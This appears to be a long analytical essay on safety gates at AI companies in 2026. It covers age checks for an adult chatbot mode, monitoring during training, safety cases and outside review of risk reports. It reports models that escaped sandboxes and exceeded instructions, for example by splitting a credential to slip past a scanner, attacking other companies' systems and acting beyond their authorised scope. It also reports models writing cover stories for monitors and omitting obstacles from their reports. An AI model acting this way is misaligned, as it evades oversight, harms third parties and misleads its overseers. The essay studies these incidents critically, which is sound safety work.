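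Blocking eleven adults per minor may be acceptable if each adult only has to take a selfie to regain access. If four in five of the blocked adults verified their age, the strict setting would leave 27,000 shut out, and 108,000 would have shown their face or papers to keep using the service as before. Altman called asking for identity documents a privacy compromise for adults but a "worthy tradeoff". The burden is greater for people who have no accepted document or don't want a chatbot account linked to one. They lose more than erotica, because the teen rules also forbid help with a short story that depicts a suicide, which was one of Altman's examples of adult freedom.

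Simo wanted the system to recognise teenagers without misjudging adults. Changing the cutoff cannot improve both, so doing that requires better signals. OpenAI said that running the system would help it learn which signals improve accuracy.

The acceptable error rate also depends on what the check protects. A teenager who passes as an adult now gets the ordinary ChatGPT, which still refuses explicit requests. With adult mode, the same mistake would give that teenager access to erotica. OpenAI could therefore consider a system accurate enough to roll out in January but too inaccurate for adult mode without contradicting itself.

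Even an age check with no errors would achieve little if the version it sends teenagers to doesn't work. In October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that the promised guardrails were not working (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The product failed in five key areas, and the group called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

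### Why OpenAI stopped

Minors getting through was only one of the objections to adult mode, and the only one that a better age check could answer.

OpenAI's engineers had trouble controlling the sexual content. They had trained earlier models to avoid it. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reports that models trained on data that included sexual material also produced illegal scenarios such as incest, which were hard to filter out. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* adds that the company was struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking non-consensual scenarios and child sexual abuse material. A gate can address this problem, but it needs a second safeguard, applied to the model's output, that must meet its own bar.

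OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight outside experts, objected to the feature itself. When the company briefed them in January, they unanimously agreed that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees worried about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and the loss of real relationships. Others doubted that the product fitted the company's stated mission of benefiting humanity.

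Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". OpenAI was also trying to focus on its main products, and it announced the end of its video app Sora in the same week as the hold.

It is hard to say which of these was decisive. The Next Web suggests it may have been the investors, and the dates fit. OpenAI had already told its advisers that it would go ahead despite their concerns, and it stopped two months later, after money and priorities had also become issues. But lawsuits over users' deaths were mounting in the same months, which gave the company a reason to take both the advisers and the investors more seriously. The reports don't establish that OpenAI held the feature back because the age check had missed its bar.

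Even a perfect age check would not address the advisers' main objection, because they also feared for adults. A gate could address it with a different safeguard. OpenAI could, for instance, limit how long erotic conversations run, extend to adults the teen version's rule against implying that the chatbot has feelings, and require a trial to show that dependence stays below a stated rate. The advisers might still oppose the release, but they and OpenAI would then be disagreeing about evidence. No safeguard would satisfy someone who thinks an AI company with OpenAI's mission should not sell erotica at all, because that person wants a ban.

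Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* quotes the company as finding too little "empirical evidence" on how erotic chats affect people. That is a sensible reason to wait, since a chatbot can adapt to its reader over months, which a novel cannot do. But OpenAI has not named a safeguard or a finding that would settle whether to release the feature, so for now the hold is a delay rather than a safety gate. Research on long-term effects needs people who use such a product. OpenAI could study volunteers, or customers of smaller companies that already sell erotic chat, but if it does neither, the evidence may never arrive. Adults who want the feature could fairly object that nobody asks publishers of erotic fiction for such proof.

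### Grok, where the restrictions came afterwards

Elon Musk's company xAI is an example of what can happen when safeguards come after release. People used its chatbot Grok to make fabricated sexual images of real people, including children, which drew condemnation around the world, according to The Star. xAI restricted the image tool in January 2026, too late to recall the images that had already spread. OpenAI's engineers, by contrast, ran into illegal scenarios while adult mode was still switched off. The delay meant that adults went without a feature they had never had, and OpenAI may have lost some revenue.

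An age check would have done little to protect Grok's victims, because adults can make such images too, and the person harmed is the one in the picture. The safeguard has to limit what the model produces. OpenAI planned to launch adult mode with explicit text but no explicit images, audio or video, which would have prevented this kind of harm however often the age check failed.

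## Gates on training and internal use when the model itself may misbehave

A gate at release protects against misuse by users. It comes too late if the model itself misbehaves, because a model can take harmful actions as soon as its developer connects it to tools and a network, possibly months before release.

A model can misbehave at three points. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for succeeding at tasks, so a model that finds a forbidden shortcut may learn to look for more of them. In testing, evaluators often switch safeguards off and tell the model to attack something. In internal deployment, a lab uses its own model for its own work, before or without releasing it, and the model handles the company's real code and accounts.

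OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release them. When OpenAI placed Astra at that level, it explained the requirement by saying that severe cyber harm could come from malicious users or from the model taking unauthorised actions that no user wanted. The second danger also exists when the model is used inside the company.

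The one-line rule also applies to these gates. The behaviour B is a training run, a test or a kind of internal access, and the group G is the company's own staff. The safeguards are isolation from other systems, monitoring, and alignment training, which teaches the model to act as its developers intend. Identity checks don't help, because the model may misbehave even when everyone with access is honest.

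### The model that kept trying

The best-described early case is a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods, and which disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that when a limited number of staff used the model, it often looked for a way out of its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model's programs away from everything else. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox.

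In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better training method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions say to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, and uploaded its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records credit the method. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 set one of those records while another company was testing it on the same contest.

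In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never received the whole credential. It said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

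OpenAI paused internal access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks, because it had found that losing them was part of the problem. It added a monitor that reviews the whole task, since a series of steps can be unacceptable even if each one looks acceptable. The monitor can stop the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

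OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks.

This was a real gate, with a condition and a test, but the test was modest. Replays of known failures are weak evidence about new ones, and OpenAI noted that a model does not always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay. "Low severity" also somewhat understates the missed cases. In one of them, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the command did nothing only because it timed out.

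### Stating a standard for conduct

A company that sets a gate against misuse can list the outputs it wants to prevent. A working exploit, for example, is dangerous whoever asked for it, and testers can check whether the model produced one. For the model's own conduct, OpenAI has mainly used two standards that are harder to turn into tests: the model should stay within what the user authorised, and it should honestly report what it did.

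The GitHub upload shows the difficulty with the first. Uploading a file was harmless, and in most such contests the user would have wanted it. Here it violated one instruction, which conflicted with another. A person might also have been unsure which instruction to follow, but not whether to break out of the sandbox. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford says that being asked to achieve a goal does not give a system permission to take any action that might help. That principle is right, but an agent takes thousands of small actions that nobody has explicitly permitted, and someone has to decide which of them the task implied.

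A model's report on a piece of software can omit that one of the tests never ran, even if every sentence in it is true. Whether the omission is deceptive depends on whether the user would have wanted to know, and on whether the model had any indication of that. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, says a model's report should include actions it could not complete.

A model can also cause harm while following instructions. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real companies during hacking exercises. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, they were doing what evaluators had asked and could not detect that the fictional network included real machines. A perfectly behaved model would probably have done the same. The evaluators were responsible for isolating the exercise properly, which was the only safeguard that would have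 worked.

Anthropic looked for these incidents about five months after the earliest one, and only after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. Its review covered 141,006 runs. Assuming each affected company was involved in a single run, the rate is about one run in 47,000. A test of 1,000 runs would have roughly a 2 percent chance of including an event that rare, and even a test of 54,000 runs would have nearly a one in three chance of missing it. A company can therefore show before a run starts that bad conduct is not common, but it has to monitor the model's real work to show that such conduct is rare enough.

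### August: two weeks without reinforcement learning

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model involved was unreleased, so no gate on release could have prevented the attack.

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then decided about each kind of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This was narrower than the pause in frontier training described in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In its post of 18 August, OpenAI said it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and smaller training runs continued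 under stricter controls.

The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI also kept many tasks involving Astra and other cyber models paused until it had moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

The most concrete new requirement was monitoring. OpenAI previously monitored the uses it thought riskiest. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. As in Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguard, small detectors read the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to larger systems, which in this case examine the reasoning and actions of the whole task. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of that. If the system finds that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security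 and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

That last rule is unusually exact for this field, and it means that the run stops if there is doubt. Whether the response is fast enough depends on the model. The two steps together could take an hour, which is quick compared with the 29 hours Astra needed for its first chain of attacks on a browser. But the long-running model found a weakness in its sandbox in an hour. The response time is therefore adequate only if the detectors are triggered by the search for a weakness rather than by the escape.

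OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as running it. A company always has other uses for that compute and must set it aside for every run, whereas it only has to build a sandbox once.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, and its account of the condition for restarting changed slightly. On 18 August it was holding the run while it tested its safeguards and gathered "more evidence of alignment". On 1 September it wrote that it had restarted the run once new safety and security requirements for the training environment were in place. Those requirements matter, but they concern the environment rather than the model's alignment.

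The same post did contain such evidence for Astra. OpenAI had built decoy tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public version's safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests. Astra never did, and still solved some of the tasks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol (OpenAI's safety overview). These are large improvements, but the run that OpenAI restarted was for future versions of Astra, which may not behave as well.

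### September: a second pause and a cancelled release

The next failure came within weeks, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. It again paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

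In August OpenAI had described network controls that would keep a single compromised program from reaching the internet. Either those controls did not yet cover the environment where the September model ran, or they had a hole that OpenAI's testing had missed. Either way, OpenAI had restarted its largest run before its research environments were as secure as it wanted them to be.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after 11 days, and identifies the weakness as a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. On 23 October, three weeks after the restart if that date is right, OpenAI announced that it had resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. By then it had tightened its security controls and barred internet access during frontier training, according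 to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

Outsiders can't check a condition that depends on the company's confidence. The ban on internet access is much better, because it doesn't depend on predicting what the model will do, and an inspector could check it. It also explains how 11 days could be enough, since changing a network takes less time than changing a model's character. But the ban still depends on the network being configured correctly, and the September model had got online through a configuration error.

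During this pause, on 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The model was due to power ChatGPT and Codex the following month. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it accurately reported its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, the same trait that had made the long-running model both useful and troublesome.

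Beaumont called the decision a delay, but other reports describe a cancellation. Davis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying base model for further research.

This is the best evidence so far that a gate on conduct can stop a product. OpenAI had finished a model that was expected to launch, and no outsider could have discovered the two regressions if the company had kept quiet. Baronchelli compared the decision to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate it. But he also said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Barez noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined its two standards.

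The reported results suggest that one of OpenAI's tests is whether a model behaves at least as well as the one before it. This test is easier to apply than an absolute limit, and it prevents the company from accepting slightly worse behavior with each new model. But it can be too lax when capabilities are rising, because a model that oversteps as often as its predecessor but is much better at breaking into computers is more dangerous.

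### What had changed by November

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. The new models went into ChatGPT's work product, Codex and the API, where they act on users' files and accounts and where overstepping matters most.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that, according to the card, the models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that resemble long working tasks. But they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. So overstepping, one of the two kinds of failure that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, seems to have returned to roughly its earlier level, while reporting, the other, was still worse in at least one respect.

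Two explanations could reconcile this with the September decision. The remaining problem may have been much smaller than GPT-6.1's, or OpenAI's bar may allow one measure to get worse if the others hold up. Either could be reasonable, but a published limit, such as the share of reports that may omit a known obstacle, would show which explanation is correct.

OpenAI wrote that it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to the new models and had strengthened its internal security against both misuse and unauthorised behaviour by the models. Most of the specific requirements come from its announcements between August and October:

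| Stage | What OpenAI requires | What it still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing with tools | Isolated environments, no internet access during frontier training, monitoring, and a pause if staff cannot clear a serious alert within 30 minutes | Whether there is enough evidence of aligned behaviour to start or continue |
| Internal use | An alignment evaluation that can block the model, monitoring of whole tasks including written reasoning, encryption of saved copies of the model | Whether the evaluation results are good enough |
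| Release | Protection against misuse and against the model's own unauthorised actions, with monitoring that can stop a customer's task | Whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

The security measures in the middle column are specific enough for an auditor to check. The judgements in the right column mostly concern the model's character, and the evidence for them is getting weaker. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that if tests become more misleading with each model, an unchanged score means OpenAI is losing ground. He also thinks that monitoring reasoning is no longer useful where it matters most, or soon won't be.

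Mowshowitz is probably right about the direction. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result gives no evidence about how it behaves outside the test. But a model that can evade a monitor may not be inclined to, and Mowshowitz accepts that, for now, monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Actions are harder to hide than thoughts, which is a reason to rely on isolation and records of what the model did, even though OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection.

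### Whether keeping a model internal makes it safe

A week after the GPT-6.2 release, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Researchers had found those models difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and had seen some of them hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option under debate inside the companies was to keep frontier models for internal use only.

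The sources are anonymous and the report gives no test results, so outsiders cannot judge how severe these failures were. But several cases from 2026 show what unreleased models do, so readers can still examine the last proposal.

Internal use is valuable as a stage before release. It almost completely removes the danger of outsiders jailbreaking the model, since they would first have to steal the weights or recruit an insider. A company can also monitor a few hundred of its own researchers far more closely than millions of customers, and can switch the model off without breaking anyone's product. OpenAI found the long-running model's faults because the first users were few and closely monitored.

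A gate on release does much less about the model's own conduct. The Hugging Face attack, the upload to GitHub and the September internet access all involved models that OpenAI had not released. A model can be more dangerous inside the company than outside in one respect, because researchers often run it without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

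An internal model also tends to have more access than a customer's agent, which usually reaches only that customer's files. It may write the company's code, run experiments and help to train its successor, so a hidden fault could spread into later models. Fewer people would be looking for such faults. Outside testers, bug hunters and users have found many of the weaknesses in public models, but a company that never releases a model has to rely on its own staff, who may be under pressure to get on with the work.

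An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills much the same thing: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. It said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and that it had delayed a recent model's early training to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would still put profit first.

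Mills also describes a compromise in which companies keep their frontier models internal and sell the models' output through products for business, science and mathematics. Anthropic already does something similar with its code-scanning product. This arrangement limits misuse, but the model would still be doing the work, on more tasks and for more people as the business grew, and the company would earn money from it without having to pass a release gate. The alignment evaluation before internal use, which now looks like a preliminary check, would then be the only gate a finished model had to pass before it started work.

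## How anyone can tell that a safeguard meets its bar

Every decision to open a safety gate is based on evidence, the E in the one-line rule. At most of the gates described so far, the company that wanted to open the gate also gathered the evidence and decided how much of it to publish. Outsiders can do part of this work. Their findings deserve more weight when they depend less on the company, but such outsiders usually see less.

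### Five sources of evidence

| Source | What it can establish | Who controls access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own tests | Whether known attacks work, on any version of the model and at any stage | The company | The company |
| Bug bounty | Whether a large, varied crowd finds a break under set rules | The company, which picks the model, the rules and the rewards | Mostly the company |
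| Hired red-teamers | How long skilled attackers need | The company, by contract | Usually the company |
| Government institute | The same, from testers with nothing to sell, and how the bare model behaves | The institute and the company, by agreement | The institute can publish its own report |
| Outside reviewers with internal data | Whether the company's whole argument holds, including the parts it keeps private | The company, which can end the arrangement | The reviewers write, and the company may redact |

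A company can test its safeguards earlier than anyone else and with full knowledge of how they work, but it is badly placed to notice its own oversights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that month, points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The gap made its past protection against known chemical and biological weapons look worse, though Anthropic still rated the risk no higher than "low". Red-teamers can easily miss such a gap because they attack the safeguard as the company has set it up for the test. Someone also has to check that, every day, the safeguard covers everything it should.

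A bug bounty brings in people who attack systems in ways the company's staff don't. Anthropic's February 2026 policy sets goals for the point when AI can dramatically speed up AI research, and one is to have an internal red team that is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all its bounty participants together. This goal is sensible because every jailbreak that only the bounty finds reveals a gap in the internal tests. But a company could also meet it by running a bounty that attracts few good attackers.

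Hired red-teamers, such as the firms Irregular and Trajectory Labs, can spend days on one target and get better access than the public. They also hope for another contract, which gives them a reason to accept the company's definition of what counts as breaking a safeguard, though it doesn't make their results false.

A government institute has less to lose by annoying a developer. On 4 August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on a hacking exercise it had given to Mythos 5, which was running without the safeguards that protect the public models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time but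 no longer is, so the finding was awkward for the institute as well as for Anthropic. The result is evidence about the model's conduct and doesn't show how well Fable 5's classifiers work.

Reviewers with internal data can investigate questions that external tests cannot answer. The best-known reviewers are at METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it helped shape Anthropic's first safety policy. Before Mythos 5 came out in June, METR (2026) tested it through the ordinary programming interface, with a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. The model solved some of METR's 38 hardest software tasks that no public model it had previously evaluated could solve, so METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate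 research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident answer would require more time, tests and information from the developer.

Giving outsiders access can help even before they have read anything. Anthropic's July search of its hacking exercises had found three break-ins at real companies. The company had good reason to be thorough, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that it did not come across a set of transcripts the search had missed until August, when it was assembling transcripts to share with METR. The missed set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

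### What a clean test is worth

The result that companies most like to report is that attackers tried for a long time and found nothing. How much this establishes is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose breaks arrive at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is:

*P(no breaks) = e^(−rT)*

The 95 percent upper bound is the break rate r at which a test of T hours would have had only a 5 percent chance of finding no breaks. Setting e^(−rT) to 0.05 gives rT = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3, so the bound is 3/T. For a 1,000-hour test, about the length of the public bounty before Fable 5's release, the bound is 3 breaks per 1,000 hours.

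A popular model may easily face 10,000 hours of attack. At the upper bound, attackers would break the safeguard about 30 times in those hours. The true rate may be far lower, and a clean test is consistent with a safeguard that nobody will ever break. The trouble is that it is also consistent with much worse safeguards:

| True rate, breaks per 1,000 hours | Chance of a clean 1,000-hour test | Breaks expected in 10,000 hours | Chance of at least one |
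|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 | 37% | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 5% | 30 | Almost 100% |

A safeguard with a rate of 0.1 will probably fail within 10,000 hours, yet it has a nine in ten chance of passing the test. To bring the upper bound down to one break in 10,000 hours, testers would need 30,000 hours of testing in which no one breaks the safeguard. For universal jailbreaks, even one break may be too many. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of any break in 10,000 hours is below 5 percent, a company would need about 584,000 such hours, which is a year's work for nearly 300 people.

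Real attackers don't fit the formula, and most of the differences make the risk higher than it suggests. The rate of breaks isn't constant, because attackers learn, copy each other and automate what works, and a technique developed against one company's model may work on another's. An hour of effort also achieves more when the attacker is skilled. Specialists at the UK institute needed only a few hours to get answers to single harmful requests from Fable 5. And a bounty counts only the breaks that people report. If half of those who find one keep it to themselves or sell it, 1,000 hours without a reported break is consistent with a rate of up to 6 breaks per 1,000 hours, twice the earlier figure.

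Some differences between testing and real use favour the company. Real attackers risk losing their accounts, which testers often don't, and the company can fix the breaks it learns about, so the rate of breaks may fall over time. Nobody knows the net effect of all the differences, so the bound is a poor forecast. But it does limit what a company can infer from finding no breaks. Even if the test had been ideal, 1,000 hours without a break would not establish that a safeguard can withstand 10,000 hours of attack.

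Tests that break the safeguard are often more useful than tests that don't, because they show how much time, money and skill a break takes. The company can repeat them after a repair to see whether a break now takes more.

### Laying out a safety case

A company that has test results still has to explain why they show that a release is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and offers safety cases, which are structured arguments, as one way to do so. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace safety cases back to safety-critical industries. Each safety case covers a stated use, so a model can have a good one for release to 50 vetted organisations and none for release to the public.

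A simplified example shows the parts. The main claim is that a public model, with its safeguards on, does not substantially raise the risk of serious cyberattacks. It rests on five smaller claims:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts need at least five days to break the classifiers | The testers were as skilled as likely attackers and had more freedom | Logs of red-team attacks | A faster break, or attackers with tools the testers lacked |
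| Monitoring closes an attacker's account within two days | A long attack produces many blocked requests | Detection rates and response times for staged attacks | Attackers who spread their work over many accounts |
| The company repairs a published jailbreak within a week | It has a team and a tested procedure | Timed drills and past repairs | A jailbreak that needs a redesign |
| Thieves cannot get the model's weights | Few people have access, and the company logs what they do | A security audit | An insider, or a capable state |
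| Attackers have no other route | The company has considered every plausible scenario | The list of scenarios, with outside comments | A route that nobody listed |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the claims have to be assessed together. If monitoring took two weeks instead of two days, the classifiers might still last five days and the monitor might still catch every attacker eventually, but attackers would have nine days to use the model between breaking the classifiers and being caught. Scoring each safeguard separately would not reveal this gap.

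Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a real case of this kind. Its eight main claims concern the chance that the company's own models do catastrophic harm because they are misaligned. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do damage without anyone noticing. Others are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's protections would probably prevent catastrophe from more limited misalignment. Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, corresponds to the last row of the table above.

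Anthropic argues that unknown, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" by combining four weaker conclusions. Its experience with earlier models and its assessment of how these particular models behave each lead it to judge such misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour and its knowledge of how it trained these models each lead it to the judgement "somewhat unlikely".

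This is good reasoning if the grounds are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of hidden misalignment is 20 percent before any checks, and that a sound model is four times as likely as a misaligned one to pass each of two checks. If the checks are independent and the model passes both, the chance falls to about 1.5 percent. If the same trick would fool both, the second check adds nothing, and the chance is still about 6 percent. Recognising tests is one such trick, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that models may do this more often than it believes. That would weaken its assessment of the new models and its confidence in the earlier ones, which it judged partly by similar tests.

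The report also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude may well catch errors of reasoning, but its opinion can't count for much on whether models like Claude are hiding something.

### What METR made of the August report

A critic can challenge the specific claims in a safety case, and METR did so two months later. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that, as Anthropic claimed, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low in July. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to do such harm, and much less on the safeguards or the training meant to make the models well behaved.

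Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR accepted the conclusion but, of the eight claims, relied mostly on the one about limited capabilities. A case based on limited capabilities stops holding as models become more capable, whereas one based on well-tested safeguards can still hold, at least for a while.

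METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, was its second review of the August report and again concluded that catastrophic risk had been low in July. But METR thought the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and that the report had understated how much research was speeding up.

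Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold, citing what it expected of future models. It may have reached that view independently, since both organisations were examining much of the same internal evidence. But an outside reviewer had already said publicly that the company's earlier answer might be wrong, which would have made that answer harder to maintain.

### Who has to ask for a review, and when

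Anthropic's policy of February 2026 requires a full external review only if a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the report's conclusions. When the policy took effect, Anthropic didn't think it had a highly capable model, so the policy didn't require a full external review at that point.

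Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, effectively "grading its own homework". Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations existed to do outside reviews. Williams and Freund reply that promising to work with such organisations would help create them. They still consider the Risk Reports a real step forward, because no other frontier company explained its decisions in such a structured way. Anthropic has since changed its rules on review and redaction, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to request reviews removes part of the objection.

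When a review does take place, the February terms are fairly demanding. The reviewers must understand how tests can mislead. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may not be related to, involved with or living with anyone who works there. They receive the whole Risk Report except for passages that the law requires Anthropic to withhold. They then comment on whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree and how to reduce the risk further. They must also say whether the public redactions are reasonable and whether any redacted material matters to their disagreements.

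About once a year, a separate review checks whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures. This catches skipped steps, but a company could complete every step and pass with a weak safeguard.

The weakest part of the procedure is its timing, because outside reviews come too late to hold back a release, though they can correct the company's next decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the Risk Report and decide what to do about it. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and are asked to comment within 30 days. Risk Reports appear every three to six months and are not tied to the release of a model. METR's two reviews of the report published on 14 August followed 67 and 83 days later. By then Fable 5.1 had been on general sale for weeks.

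OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced Safeguards Reports, which describe how the company designed its protections and verified that they work. A separate Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads both before release and can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its work on the most serious risks.

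So OpenAI's report is ready in time to affect the release, but nobody outside the company has to read it. The public sees only the findings that OpenAI chooses to publish with the model. A better procedure would have an outside reviewer read the full Safeguards Report before the decision. This would add some days or weeks to each release. Since both companies now release new models every month or two, they would probably have to agree on which changes are large enough to need a new review.

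Early review can also improve the company's own document. METR (2026) assessed two versions of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and listed how its reviews of them differed. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in places. METR (2026) also reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research in two rounds. Both rounds are public, so outsiders can follow the changes.

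### What the public does not get to see

For the October review, Anthropic could redact any passage or veto publication. It did neither, and METR made only small changes to the wording and improvements to the method. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a right of veto makes every published review less informative, because readers can't know whether the company blocked others.

The terms have since improved. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

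Anthropic used that authority heavily in November. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the cuts were aimed at confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

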